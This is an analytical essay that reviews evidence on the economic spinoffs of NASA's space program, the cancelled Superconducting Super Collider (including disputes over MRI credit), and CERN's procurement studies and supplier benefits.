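The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the Chase study at the request of Senator William Proxmire. GAO's *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977) noted that the study attributed $21 billion of the $23 billion to better technology and productivity, and the rest to the stimulus of government spending. GAO considered the study useful as exploratory research but concluded that it had not convincingly proved the benefits to be as large as stated. According to Hertzfeld, GAO also found the study's equation very unstable, meaning that its estimates shift a lot with modest changes to the variables or the data.

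GAO also had an objection that did not depend on the statistics. In a passage Pike quotes, it argued that the results were not crucial to deciding how much to spend on NASA's R&D, because defence procurement, energy R&D or tax cuts could have similar effects. The argument is clearly right about the stimulus. For the other $21 billion, it is right only if NASA's R&D is no better for productivity than the alternatives, and the evidence that it was better consisted of Evans's two coefficients. An advocate who uses the Chase figure therefore has to defend the difference between 0.426 and 0.074, the least reliable part of the study.

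In 1980 NASA asked Chase to repeat the work with a longer run of data. Chase could not repeat it exactly because the official statistics had changed, and some of the original variables turned out not to measure what they were supposed to. After minor corrections, the effect of NASA's R&D on productivity was not statistically different from zero. Hertzfeld added that this shows only that the method could not detect a return from NASA's R&D, not that there was none.

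The Bureau of Labor Statistics had no more success when NASA asked it to look at individual industries instead of the whole economy. It estimated returns of 15 to 30 percent on private R&D and zero to 5 percent on government R&D. It also estimated the separate effect of NASA's R&D in each of 52 industries, which was positive in three, indistinguishable from zero in 16 and negative in 33. The negative estimates do not show that NASA damaged those industries. The Bureau explained that its study period, 1960 to 1975, began at a peak of the business cycle and ended in a trough, and that NASA's spending may reflect government demand more than advances in knowledge. The business cycle problem also affects Evans's data, since he used almost the same years.

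### Adding up selected technologies

Two firms tried to measure the return by valuing particular technologies. In 1975 Mathematica studied four that NASA had helped to develop: integrated circuits, gas turbine engines, insulation for very cold liquids, and NASTRAN, a program for analysing the strength of large structures. Its analysts estimated how much sooner each had come into commercial use because of NASA's requirements, and credited NASA only with the value of that speed-up. This is close to the second measure Steinmueller proposed. They estimated the benefits from 1975 to 1984 at $7 billion in discounted 1975 dollars.

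This estimate is more careful than the ratios from growth accounting. The $7 billion is more than twice NASA's 1975 budget of $3.2 billion, but the technologies took longer than a year to develop. A fairer comparison is with the $29 billion that NASA spent up to 1969. The $7 billion is about a quarter of that, or less after adjusting for inflation. Mathematica chose four successful technologies and did not estimate their costs, since NASA's work on them was spread over many programs. Including other successes would raise the total, while the result for integrated circuits depends on how much sooner they arrived because of NASA, which Butrica's history leaves in doubt.

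Two years later Mathtech compared costs and benefits for nine products from NASA's technology transfer program. The benefit-to-cost ratios ranged from 3 to 1 for research on the motion of trains to 340 to 1 for zinc-rich coatings, with 4 to 1 for a heart pacemaker and 41 to 1 for a laser tool for cataract surgery. The costs cover adapting and transferring each technology, not developing it. Hertzfeld thought this defensible because NASA would have paid for the original development anyway to carry out its missions. It is defensible for judging whether the transfer program was worth its small cost, as Mathtech set out to do, but advocates cannot use the ratios to justify the missions, because the cost of the missions is left out.

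People kept citing the old estimates. NASA Watch's *NASA Cannot Answer A Simple Basic Question On Its Value* (2016) quotes a NASA paper that still gave ratios "from around 7 up to a 23.4 multiplier effect", based on studies dating from 1971 to 1997. The website's author also wondered where Ellen Stofan, then NASA's chief scientist, had found the 4 to 1 return she had been quoting.

### Comparing places that were ready for the space race

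The early macroeconomic estimates used data from one national economy, so they could not show how it would have grown without NASA. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) compares many local industries with one another, which provides a better counterfactual. It covers the whole space race, of which Apollo was the largest part. NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, and its contractors employed 376,700 people in 1965.

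Comparing places that won NASA contracts with places that did not would be misleading. NASA was in a hurry and bought from firms that already had promising technology, and those firms might have grown quickly anyway. Kantor and Whalley needed to know which places were suited to space work for reasons unrelated to NASA's decisions or the places' expected growth.

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the CIA wrote estimates of Soviet space technology. Kantor and Whalley used these reports, since declassified, to list the technologies that a country needed to get into space. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies and recorded which industries in which counties had been working on them. If inventors in one county's electrical industry had patented a good deal of relevant technology and those in another county had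 not, the first county's industry had "high space capability". Kantor and Whalley used the Soviet program because NASA had not chosen its technologies, so the list was independent of NASA's decisions.

To track output, Kantor and Whalley matched contract payments with manufacturing census data for large urban counties, industry by industry, from 1947 to 1992. They compared how space industries and other industries changed after the space race began, in places with high and low capability. This removes influences on a whole county, such as population growth, and influences on an industry nationwide, such as a fall in the price of steel. The counties had followed similar trends before the race, which makes it more plausible that they would have continued to do so without it. The results held when they accounted for military contracts, which often went to the same companies.

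NASA's money went to places with high space capability, and their space industries grew. In an interview with the American Economic Association, *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that employment, capital and value added (the value of a firm's output minus the cost of its materials) grew by about 35 to 50 percent relative to other places and industries. But the gains did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties, and the favoured firms grew without becoming much more productive. New technology can take decades to show its full effect, but the results for the late 1980s and early 1990s were not much larger than those for the 1960s and 1970s.

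Inventors moved to the counties where space work was expanding, so some of those counties' growth came at the expense of other counties (the additionality problem). Kantor and Whalley used a model of trade and migration between counties to check whether this made the local results misleading for the country as a whole, and concluded that the effects on other places were too small to matter.

### From 1.6 to 0.3

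In the 2023 working paper, the two economists also calculated a fiscal multiplier for NASA's payments to its contractors of about 1.6, both during the space race and afterwards. They compared this with an estimate of 1.8 from studies of local spending and an upper estimate of 2.0 from national data, and concluded that the moonshot had worked about as well as typical government spending. The working paper's abstract described "meaningful economic effects" on the space industries, but *Moonshot*, the version published in the *American Economic Review* (Kantor and Whalley 2025), describes "only modest economic effects" in its abstract. In the interview, Whalley put the multiplier at about 0.3.

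Neither the new abstract nor the interview explains the fall from 1.6 to 0.3. Both versions report substantial growth in the space industries, so the revision may concern how the two economists related that growth to NASA's spending, but this is a guess. The final figure is the one to use, but an estimate that changed by a factor of five between versions deserves less confidence than the finding of no productivity spillovers, which appears in both.

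Neither estimate shows the extra return on NASA spending that the Chase coefficients implied, so the choice between them has limited bearing on the spinoff argument. A multiplier of 1.6 is about what other government spending achieves, and 0.3 is worse than most alternatives. Since contractors' work for NASA counts as part of their own output, a figure so far below one suggests that much of it displaced other work. GAO's point about alternatives holds either way.

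Kantor and Whalley describe their estimates of spillovers as probably a lower bound, because they leave out NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres, technology that spread abroad, and effects outside manufacturing. The omitted spending looks small by number of workers, since private contractors accounted for 90 percent of NASA's workforce in 1965 and universities for 1.7 percent. The restriction to manufacturing is more serious. Communications satellites, one of the clearest commercial results of space research, mainly helped telephone companies, broadcasters and their customers. Hertzfeld reports that the satellite communications industry took about 20 years to develop fully. A comparison between counties will also tend to miss a technology that reached every county at about the same time, because it raises output in all of them. Value added also excludes consumer surplus.

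### What defenders of moonshots say

Advocates give several reasons to expect more from large missions than from ordinary spending. Kantor and Whalley cite the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argued in 2021 that research in the space race had especially high returns because NASA coordinated it well and rivalry with the Soviet Union made scientists work harder. They also cite Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson, who called in 2019 for government to spend heavily on innovation again. *Economic Impacts of Space Shuttle*, American Spacecraft's defence of the shuttle, makes the stronger claim that space programs affect the economy more than most other kinds of R&D, citing "several recent studies".

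These arguments predate the 2025 results, and the 1980 repetition of the Chase study failed to confirm the claim for the shuttle. Mazzucato's explanation of why NASA worked well could be correct without implying anything about spillovers, because an agency can coordinate its contractors well and get to the moon on time using methods that are of little use to anyone else.

The best evidence for the defenders comes from the Soviet Union. Kantor and Whalley cite Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia (2022), who found that the "science cities" the Soviet Union created for space and military research are more productive and innovative today. So spending on a mission can have lasting local effects. It is unclear why the American and Soviet results differ, but Kantor suggests the type of research matters. He thinks the space race was closer to an industrial policy, which moves money to favoured companies,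 than to a program of basic science. In his account, engineers combined existing ideas and sped up their development without adding much new knowledge. This agrees with Hertzfeld's report that about 91 percent of NASA's budget went to development and only about 9 percent to basic research.

If Kantor is right, defenders could still expect large spillovers from a mission made up mostly of basic research. Whalley prefers to judge such missions by their goals. He said the question for Apollo is how much people value sending someone to the moon and bringing them back.

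## Particle physics in the United States: the Superconducting Super Collider

In April 1969, Robert Wilson, the first director of the laboratory that became Fermilab, defended the cost of its first accelerator before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, arguing that its discoveries would justify the expense. Senator John Pastore asked whether the accelerator had anything to do with national security, and Wilson said that it did not. He compared the work with painting, sculpture and poetry, and said that it had "nothing to do directly with defending our country, except to make it worth defending" (Perricone, *Some Words of Wilson*).

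Congress paid for the accelerator, and Fermilab's *This Month in Physics History* (2018) credits Wilson and a few other physicists with persuading it. But Wilson's testimony was less risky than it looks, because Pastore supported the project, according to WIST, a website that collects quotations. Pastore had asked about defence and rivalry with the Soviet Union, not about commercial products, and Wilson did mention "a developing technology" as a long-range advantage. The historian Daniel Kevles, in *Good-bye to the SSC* (1995), gives a broader reason why physicists could make modest claims. Nuclear physics had seemed impractical until it led to the atomic bomb, so during the Cold War particle physics served as an insurance policy. If it produced another such surprise, the United States would have it first.

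### A larger machine and larger promises

The Superconducting Super Collider was to accelerate two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 53-mile ring, each to an energy of 20 trillion electron volts, and make them collide. The Tevatron at Fermilab, the most powerful American accelerator at the time, reached 0.9 trillion per beam. Physicists hoped above all to find the Higgs boson, a predicted particle needed to explain why other particles have mass. They also wanted to win back the lead in their field from CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. President Reagan endorsed the project in January 1987, and late in 1988 the Department of Energy chose a site at Waxahachie, Texas.

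Supporters of the collider promised far more than Wilson had. Leon Lederman, who succeeded Wilson at Fermilab, said the main justification was intellectual curiosity, but he and his allies also predicted new spinoffs based on the field's past ones. According to Kevles, they said that one of the smaller accelerators feeding the main ring would supply protons for treating cancer patients, and that better superconducting magnets would help with power generation and magnetically levitated trains. Lederman told the House Budget Committee that magnet research for Fermilab and other accelerators had "enabled" magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which doctors use to see soft tissue. W. Henson Moore, the deputy secretary of energy, told another committee that research on the Super Collider's own magnets had made MRI possible.

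Moore's claim can't be right. Webre reported in October 1988 that about 2,000 MRI machines were already in place. By then the Department of Energy had built eight prototypes of the collider's main magnets, and only two had been even partially successful. The cancer treatment did not need the collider. Builders finished the small linear accelerator at the start of the chain after Congress cancelled the rest, and Kevles reported that it would stay in Texas to supply protons to patients.

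The general argument from history was sounder. Webre describes ion implantation, which fires charged particles into a material's surface to change its properties. It grew out of equipment for bombarding atomic nuclei, and by the 1980s chip makers preferred it to other methods. Drug companies used accelerators to make radioactive isotopes for diagnosis, and sold $130 million worth of isotope-based drugs in 1982. But these by-products came mostly from early nuclear physics and much smaller machines, so they are weak evidence about what a 53-mile ring would add.

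### The cost and the cancellation

The price rose throughout the project's life.

| Year | Source of the estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Department of Energy | $4.4 billion in 1988 dollars |
| 1988 | Webre, after checking the department's figures for consistency | $4.5–5.1 billion in 1988 dollars |
| 1988 | Webre, assuming the average overrun on the department's last four accelerators (46 percent) | $6.4 billion in 1988 dollars |
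| 1989 | Total that Congress accepted | $5.9 billion |
| 1990 | Department of Energy, after design changes | $8.2 billion in 1990 dollars |
| 1993 | GAO, after a plan to stretch construction by three years | almost $11 billion |

The estimates do not all treat inflation the same way. The department's 1988 figure is $5.3 billion with expected inflation included, so the cost roughly doubled in five years. Webre's highest figure also proved too low, since two years of inflation cannot explain the gap between $6.4 billion and $8.2 billion.

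The federal government had assured Congress that a third of the money for the collider would come from outside the federal budget. At the 1990 price, that meant $2.7 billion. Texas promised $1 billion, and much of the rest was supposed to come from Japan. By 1992 the only foreign pledge was $50 million of goods and services from India.

In 1989 the House of Representatives voted 331 to 92 to go ahead with construction of the collider, as Riordan (2016) notes in *A bridge too far*. In June 1992 it voted 232 to 181 to stop, but the Senate saved the project. The House voted against the collider again in June 1993, by 280 to 150, and the Senate saved it again. On October 19, 1993, the House rejected it for the last time, by 282 to 143. The project had spent about $2 billion and dug about 15 miles of tunnel.

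### What an order for 10,000 magnets would do

Cheaper superconducting magnets, which Webre examined closely, were the most plausible by-product of the Super Collider. A superconducting magnet is a coil of special wire that carries current without resistance when cooled to near absolute zero. With ordinary magnets, the ring would have had to be several times larger to hold protons of the same energy. The design called for 7,680 magnets, each 17 metres long, to bend the beams and 1,776 shorter ones to focus them, about 9,500 in all. American manufacturers were making 400 to 600 superconducting magnets a year.

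Some people hoped that the collider's order would do for magnets what missiles and Apollo were thought to have done for integrated circuits. The collider would have bought some 2,000 magnets a year for about five years, four times what the whole American industry was making. Webre expected the industry to surge, mature in two or three years, and then shrink almost as fast towards its old size. During the boom, other customers might be unable to get magnets and might design their products to do without them. Afterwards, manufacturers with too much capacity might not find buyers and would have little reason to spend money on research, so the industry could end up worse off.

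Whether this would happen depended mainly on how much cheaper magnets became, since a large enough drop in price would bring in new buyers. Webre pointed out that what manufacturers learn from practice mostly saves labour. The physicists designing the collider had put the cost of the long magnets at $796 million, of which labour was only $137 million, or about 17 percent. Another 10 percent went on items such as fees, storage and allowances for rejected parts, which practice might also reduce. The remaining 73 percent was materials and components, and the makers of those, such as the iron plates in the magnet's yoke, were unlikely to change their methods because of one customer. If experience and automation cut the first two items by 20 percent, the price of a magnet would fall by

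0.20 × 27% ≈ 5.4%.

The superconducting cable was a better prospect, because about half of its cost was labour, research and other things besides raw material. Cable made up about 30 percent of the cost of a magnet. If cable makers cut their non-material costs by 20 to 40 percent, the magnet would become cheaper by another

0.30 × 0.50 × (20% to 40%) = 3% to 6%.

Webre estimated a total price cut of 10 to 15 percent "under the most optimistic assumptions", although his own steps add up to between 8.4 and 11.4 percent. He did not think a cut of either size would create many new uses for the magnets. It would have had to raise ordinary sales about fourfold to keep the factories as busy as the collider had.

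The designers had already assumed that cable would become cheaper, and Webre's 20 to 40 percent reduction was in addition to that, so the fall from actual 1988 prices would have been somewhat larger than he calculated. But the magnet wire was made from a rare alloy, niobium-titanium, and Webre warned that its few producers might raise their prices once they knew how much the collider had to buy.

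His percentages allow a rough estimate of the annual saving. The long magnets were to cost about $104,000 each. If other customers bought 500 magnets a year at that price, a 15 percent cut would save them about $7.8 million a year. Magnets for medical scanners are a different product and may well have cost several times as much, and the market was growing. But even if the market had been worth ten times as much, the saving would have been $78 million a year, well below the $270 million a year the department expected to spend just on running the collider.

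Supporters also argued that the order would attract large companies to an industry of small ones and demonstrate the technology to everyone else. Webre thought that cable makers would probably benefit, but that the 2,000 scanners in hospitals had already demonstrated the technology. He did not expect the work to help with the ceramic superconductors that physicists had recently discovered, which work at higher temperatures and looked more promising commercially. Making the collider's cable required skill in drawing thousands of fine metal filaments to an even thickness, and ceramics have to be handled quite differently. He was just as sceptical of European studies that found large gains among CERN's suppliers.

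### Did the Tevatron make MRI possible?

The superconductivity claim that advocates relied on most was about the past. MRI puts the body in a strong magnetic field, tips its hydrogen nuclei with a second, oscillating field, and times how fast they return, which differs from tissue to tissue. In *Deconstruction*, an article in a magazine published by two American particle physics laboratories, Cofield traces the science from Isidor Rabi's experiments in 1937 to Paul Lauterbur's first image in 1973. A year later, Fermilab began building what became the Tevatron. MRI and the Tevatron needed magnetic fields of similar strength, and neither project could get enough superconducting wire.

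According to Cofield, companies in Canada, China and Brazil normally sold the metal alloys by the kilogram, but Fermilab began buying them by the ton. The laboratory gave the metal to wire manufacturers with instructions for making long, flawless lengths. It did not patent these methods, so any company could use them for other customers. Webre adds that no commercial supplier could provide the 990 magnets the Tevatron needed, so Fermilab and its contractors had to develop the procedure themselves, from making the cable to protecting the magnets when they suddenly lost superconductivity. He wrote that the project had created a superconducting cable industry, which made MRI machines possible.

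Physicists outside the field objected to the larger claims that grew out of this story. Philip Anderson had won a Nobel Prize for work on condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids, including superconductors. In a 2013 letter quoted in the blog post *Anderson 90th* (Woit, 2013), he remembered a senator thanking the particle physicist Steven Weinberg for his role in MRI, which had helped treat one of the senator's relatives. Anderson called the incident "a bit of a bitter pill" because he and his close friends had done most of the basic research behind the scanner's magnets.

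Berlincourt supported him in *Supermagnets* (2014), crediting practical superconducting magnets to four researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories who published their result in 1961. They used a compound of niobium and tin, and others later found niobium-titanium easier to use. Berlincourt said that none of the pioneers were particle physicists, and that particle physics laboratories did little to develop the magnets until others had shown that they worked. He quoted a Fermilab publicity booklet's claim that the "underlying magnet technology" for MRI came from particle physics. The Department of Energy's Office of Science still makes a milder version of this claim in *Benefits of HEP*, which lists the superconducting wire in MRI magnets among the applications of particle physics.

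Nicolaas Bloembergen, another Nobel laureate, told Congress in 1991 that neither the magnets, the magnet industry, nor MRI had come primarily from accelerators. He later wrote to a Fermilab official that "MRI would be alive and well today even if Fermilab had never existed."

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anderson and Berlincourt are right about who did the basic research, and Berlincourt himself praised Fermilab for applying the technology on an unprecedented scale. Advocates can still claim that Fermilab's orders made good wire available sooner and more cheaply. Bloembergen could be right that MRI would exist anyway, and the orders could still have greatly benefited patients who got their scans a few years earlier. But none of these accounts estimates how many years Fermilab saved, so the value of the by-product that advocates cited most often is unknown. It is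 also a poor guide to the Super Collider, which would have placed a second large order with an existing industry.

Physicists were still arguing about spinoffs long after the collider was cancelled. John Waymouth wrote to *Physics Today* that particle physics never produced permanent jobs for anyone outside the field. Roos (2012) replied in *On the value of particle physics* that his group at Vanderbilt University had built strong magnets to study a short-lived particle. With help from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the group then used the magnets to show that niobium-tin stayed superconducting in a field of 14 tesla, 6 tesla higher than anyone had observed before. Several of his students made careers in applied superconductivity.

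Waymouth (2012), in *Low-energy tools underlie high-energy physics*, replied that Roos had supported Waymouth's own argument, because the magnets depended on the physics of ordinary matter, not on anything particle physicists had discovered. He thought the world would have gained more if CERN's magnet money had gone to superconducting cables for carrying electricity from wind and solar farms to cities. He wrote that all research has unexpected by-products, and that this is a good reason for the public to support science. But he argued that they can't be a reason to choose one program over another, because nobody can predict them.

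Spinoffs by definition lie outside the research that produced them, so Waymouth's complaint that the magnets had nothing to do with particle physics itself misses the point. His argument about choosing between programs is much better. Webre gives the best answer to it, arguing that particle physicists constantly need instruments that nobody has built yet, so their projects are more likely to yield new technology than research that uses existing equipment. That might justify slightly preferring particle physics to, say, a purely theoretical field, but not to a rival program that also builds new instruments, or to spending the money directly on superconducting cables.

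### Anderson, Lederman and Weinberg

Anderson had argued against the collider in *The Case Against the SSC* (1987), an article in *The Scientist*. He said he opposed it only insofar as it competed for resources that he thought were needed more elsewhere. He organised the article around four slogans, each meant to cast doubt on a myth supporting the unique value of particle physics. The first attacked a slide his colleagues liked to show, with a scale running from lengths far smaller than any particle to the size of the cosmos. They would say that scientists already knew everything about the middle of the scale, where people and their atoms are. Anderson replied that nobody knew what drives the new high-temperature superconductors, what makes a snowflake, or how the mind or the economy works, and that particle physics would never be of the slightest direct help with such questions.

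In 1989 Anderson also made an economic argument to Congress. "Dollar for dollar," he testified, condensed-matter physicists had "spun off a lot more billions than the particle physicists". This was also a spinoff argument, but a more useful kind, because it compared two ways of spending the same money. He also said that particle physics received about ten times as much money per scientist as other fields. The gap appears smaller in Webre's figures. Particle physicists were about 3 percent of basic researchers and received 6.6 percent of the federal money, a little over twice the average per scientist, though Anderson may have been comparing them with a narrower group.

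Lederman replied in the same newspaper with *The SSC Deserves Better Criticism* (1987). He wrote that every major project in history, including the pyramids and the Panama Canal, had had its critics, and that requiring unanimity would have stopped them all. He also noted that Anderson had opposed the building of Fermilab in 1970 and had written an article the next year called "Are These Machines Necessary?", and he said that history had proved all of Anderson's projections wrong. That is a fair reason to treat Anderson's forecasts with caution, but he could have been wrong about what Fermilab would achieve and still be right that $4.4 billion would do more good in other sciences.

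People disagreed about whether the collider's budget would come at the expense of other research. Webre calculated that construction would cost about $600 million a year, equal to 13 percent of all federal spending on basic research outside the life sciences. Reagan's officials insisted that this would be new money, but Riordan calls that "a convenient fiction", since Congress decided the budget each year. Physicists in other fields grew more alarmed in 1990, when Congress capped total discretionary spending, which includes research. Woit, a mathematician, thought their worry was misplaced and remembered telling colleagues that cancelling the collider would only mean less money for science in total. Both views could be right at different times. The caps made the collider more likely to displace other research while it was being funded, but they did not require Congress to give its budget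 to other scientists after it was cancelled.

Weinberg defended the collider mainly for the knowledge it would bring. He told the public and Congress that physicists were "desperate" for it because they were "stuck" in their search for a final theory of nature's forces and particles. He agreed with Anderson that condensed-matter physics was underfunded and that too many students chose particle physics for its glamour. In an essay that Jacobs (2012) quotes, Weinberg recalled a radio discussion with a congressman who opposed the collider. The congressman said that the country had to set priorities. Weinberg asked whether learning the laws of nature deserved a high one, and the congressman said "No."

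Weinberg's argument does not depend on claims about wire or scanners, so nobody could refute it by checking who invented them. But it is hard to use for comparing projects, and Webre thought that nobody could easily say whether progress in physics matters more than progress in biology. The Super Collider also wasn't needed to find the Higgs boson, which CERN found in 2012 with a smaller machine built largely inside an existing tunnel. Riordan argues that a cheaper American collider, perhaps an extension of Fermilab costing about a billion dollars, would probably have survived the budget cuts and found the particle long before CERN did. Weinberg also had an interest in the project. He taught at the University of Texas, and Physics Today reported in August 1987 that he sat on the commission that the state had created to help win it.

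### How much the spinoff claims mattered in Congress

Congress heard much the same promises about spinoffs when it approved the collider as when it cancelled it, so they do not explain why the votes in favour fell from 331 to 143. In the meantime, the cost and the budget deficit had changed and the Cold War had ended. *Looking Back* (1993), published by the American Institute of Physics (AIP) eight days after the last vote, gave nine explanations, none of which concerns spinoffs. They include the rising price, the missing foreign money, poor bookkeeping and the large number of newly elected members who had promised to cut spending. Under "economic benefits", AIP discusses jobs, and notes that Congress kept the space station, which had many of the same problems but supported far more jobs, spread more widely across the country.

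Kevles also thinks contracts mattered more than technology. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, the collider's most important ally in the Senate, had opposed it until General Dynamics committed to making the magnets at a factory in his state. In the House, supporters pointed to some 20,000 contracts spread across most states, but five states had received the great majority of the money. Jim Slattery, who led the opposition with Sherwood Boehlert, told members that most states would pay far more for the project than they got back.

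There is some direct evidence that members of Congress considered the by-products and found them insufficient. In May 1993 Senator John Warner presented a GAO report on the project's effect on national security. It found no direct effect, but possible indirect help from stronger superconducting magnets and from work for defence contractors. Members repeated this point in both chambers. Kevles concludes that such benefits were enough while the Soviet Union existed but not afterward. If so, rivalry with the Soviet Union allowed Wilson to do without spinoff claims in 1969, and after it ended, such claims were not enough to save the collider in 1993.

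The spinoff claims may even have done some harm. Many members of Congress wanted foreign governments to share the cost but did not want to give jobs or new technology to economic competitors. So the more valuable the spinoffs sounded, the harder it was to offer other countries a fair share in return for their money. The claims about MRI also angered physicists whose support would have helped. Anderson told Congress that "the saddest sight of all" was government officials misleading it while his particle physics colleagues sat by. One correspondent wrote to Physics Today (1993) that particle physics was the real beneficiary, because collider detectors depended on devices built by electrical and materials engineers, which he called "spin-ins". In the House, Boehlert used the promises to ridicule the project, saying that the collider would not cure cancer or male-pattern baldness, or guarantee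 the Chicago Cubs a World Series victory.

It is hard to say how many votes the project lost because of this. Riordan thinks the public quarrel among physicists helped undermine fairly broad support in the House. *Opening Round in Superconducting Super Collider Debate* (AIP, 1993) reports that Boehlert told a hearing that a former officer of the American Physical Society had started him toward opposing the project, though another member said at the same hearing that physicists had convinced him of its merits. Weinberg thought a statement by the society's president had done real damage, but that Anderson's testimony was so honest that it probably helped the collider. Woit doubts that either man's testimony influenced the decision much. The size of the final defeat supports his view, since the collider's supporters would have had to change the minds of 70 members to win.

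## Particle physics in Europe: CERN's suppliers, the Web and cost-benefit studies

Supporters of the Super Collider could also cite research from their main rival, CERN, which had been asking its suppliers since the 1970s what its contracts were worth to them. In 1987 a House committee reprinted CERN's latest study, from 1984, in the record of its hearings on the collider. According to the study, every Swiss franc CERN spent on high-technology contracts brought its contractors three francs of extra sales to other customers.

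### Three francs for every franc

Schmied (1977), in *A study of economic utility resulting from CERN contracts*, reported the first round of interviews, in which some 130 European firms estimated how much their CERN contracts had increased their sales and reduced their costs. Schmied called the total "economic utility". Up to 1978 it came to 1,665 million francs, about 4.2 times the 394 million francs of sales to CERN.

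For their 1984 study, Marilena Bianchi-Streit and her colleagues classed 519 of CERN's roughly 6,000 suppliers as high-technology and interviewed 160 of them. They asked managers how much CERN contracts from 1973 to 1982 had added, or would add, to their firms' other sales up to 1987. A manager might first estimate how much the work for CERN had improved production methods, and then how much the better methods had raised sales. Webre, who examined the study in an appendix to his report on the Super Collider, thought this stepwise questioning was complicated enough to keep deliberate exaggeration to a minimum.

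The raw answers gave a ratio of 4.2. The researchers then removed irregular data, mostly from electronics firms, and subtracted sales that they thought were due to CERN contracts from before 1973. After they scaled the results up to all 519 firms, the ratio was 3.0.

| Sector | Sales to CERN (million 1977 francs) | Extra sales to others (million 1977 francs) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics, optics, computers | 537 | 2,245 | 4.2 |
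| Electrical equipment | 472 | 1,025 | 2.2 |
| Vacuum, cryogenics, superconductivity | 152 | 400 | 2.6 |
| Steel and welding | 104 | 255 | 2.5 |
| Precision mechanics | 111 | 155 | 1.4 |
| All | 1,378 | 4,080 | 3.0 |

More than half of the extra sales were in electronics, optics and computers, which were growing quickly in those years regardless of CERN's purchases. Only a tenth came from vacuum, cryogenics and superconductivity, where CERN's needs were most unusual.

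The interviews took place between May 1982 and June 1984, so a substantial part of the extra sales was a forecast. Forty of the firms had also taken part in the earlier study, which let the researchers compare those firms' earlier forecasts with their actual sales. Individual managers had often been wrong, but their errors roughly cancelled out, and the total forecast was close to what the firms sold. This supports the sales forecasts, but it doesn't show that managers correctly judged how much of those sales was due to CERN.

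The ratio also applies only to high-technology contracts, which were a small part of CERN's budget. *Technology Transfer and Technological Learning through CERN's procurement activity* (Bianchi-Streit 2004), a set of slides from a later talk, put the utility generated by 1987 at 60 percent of what CERN had cost. So even if every figure in the study is right, the suppliers' gains did not cover CERN's costs, which people who quote "three to one" seldom mention.

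### Whose sales were they?

Webre objected mainly to the assumption that every extra sale was new to the economy, which he called "100 percent additionality". He thought the conventional assumption was that none of the sales were new, and that CERN therefore bore the burden of proof.

The CERN researchers had argued that the contractors sold in growing markets and so were not taking sales from other firms. Webre replied that firms in a growing market expect to grow, and that CERN's contractors might have taken growth that other firms would have had. The researchers had also argued that CERN bought only the most advanced products, so its contractors' competitors had to improve to keep up. Webre thought this overstated, since not all of CERN's equipment is ahead of its field. He also found counterexamples in the study. One firm had used its CERN contracts to get into a trade association and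 won more orders as a result, probably at the expense of firms outside the association.

The study gives no estimate of how many of the sales were new, so the best one can do is to try different shares.

| Share of extra sales that is new | New sales per franc of contract | New sales as a share of CERN's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 francs | 60% |
| 63% | 1.90 francs | 38% |
| 25% | 0.75 francs | 15% |
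| 0% | none | none |

If only a quarter of the sales were new, a franc of CERN contracts would have generated less than a franc of new sales. The most favourable share with some evidence behind it is 63 percent. CERN's first study had found that about 33 percent of the added sales replaced imports from outside Europe and another 30 percent were exports outside Europe. Webre acknowledged that these sales are entirely new from a strictly European point of view. They are not new to the world, and the workers who filled the orders might otherwise have made something else. He also thought many of the study's conclusions might not apply in the United States, where firms already led in the most advanced electronics. According to the study, CERN contracts helped small firms export to other countries in the European Community, but Webre thought a small American firm should need little help to sell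 in another state.

Webre did accept that CERN had probably increased total sales of high-technology products by advancing the technology. But nobody knew by how much, and people kept citing the ratio in public discussion. The laboratory's magazine, CERN Courier (2003), cited multipliers from 2.7 for the European Space Agency to 3.7 for CERN, and described them as a return "for the supplier". That description is accurate, but taxpayers need to know the return to society as a whole.

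### What the suppliers' accounts show

All these figures rest on what managers told interviewers. *The economic impact of technological procurement for large-scale research infrastructures* (Castelnovo, Florio and colleagues, 2018) used company accounts and patent records instead. CERN gave the researchers its records of orders for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the 27-kilometre accelerator built between 1993 and 2008. The records covered 1,296 suppliers with orders of more than 10,000 francs, and 365 of these had published accounts for a long enough period between 1991 and 2014.

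Every firm in this sample eventually became a supplier, but their first orders came in different years. Castelnovo and colleagues compared how firms' results changed from year to year before and after the first order, using firms that had not yet received one as the comparison group. They controlled for each firm's size and permanent characteristics, conditions in its country, and events that affected all firms in a given year.

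After their first CERN order, firms invested more in intangible assets (a rough stand-in for research spending), filed more patents, sold more per employee and earned higher profits. To find out why, Castelnovo and colleagues separated suppliers of high-technology products from suppliers of ordinary ones. The reputation gained from supplying CERN should help both groups, while learning from difficult technical work should mainly help the high-technology group. Intangible investment and operating profit rose only in the high-technology group. This supports the learning explanation, although the estimated rise in profit margins was larger among ordinary suppliers. That estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

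This is better evidence than the surveys, because company accounts do not depend on a manager's memory or goodwill. CERN's orders also do not simply go to the most promising firms, because its purchasing rules often favour the cheapest acceptable bid, or bidders from member states that have received less than their share of contracts. But Castelnovo and colleagues describe their result as a correlation, and there are several reasons not to read it as the effect of CERN.

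A firm may win its first CERN order because it has just expanded or hired good engineers, in which case it would have grown anyway. The size of the estimates suggests that something like this happened. Profit margins in the sample averaged 4.7 percent. After the first order, the yearly change in margin was about 0.85 percentage points higher, which would add 8.5 points after ten years if it continued. That seems far too much for a customer that the average firm supplied in only about two different years. Revenue growth rose by some €31 million a year, although the median firm's total revenue was only about €11 million, so a few very large companies probably account for much of that increase.

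The method also cannot show whether the suppliers' gains are additional for the economy as a whole. If a supplier wins an order that would otherwise have gone to a firm still waiting for its first CERN contract, the supplier's sales rise and the comparison group's sales fall. The estimate then counts the same order twice, although the economy gains nothing. The sample excludes Swiss companies, which made up 30 percent of the suppliers, because they do not have to publish accounts.

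According to the University of Milan's *Lezione 3.5 Benefici per le imprese 2* (2023), a set of lecture slides, CERN's suppliers took as long as five to eight years after their first order to turn the experience into patents, much longer than firms usually need to patent their research. The lecturers attribute the delay to the difficulty of finding commercial uses for scientific work. If they are right, even the by-products of construction arrive slowly, and a longer delay makes it harder to rule out other causes of the patents.

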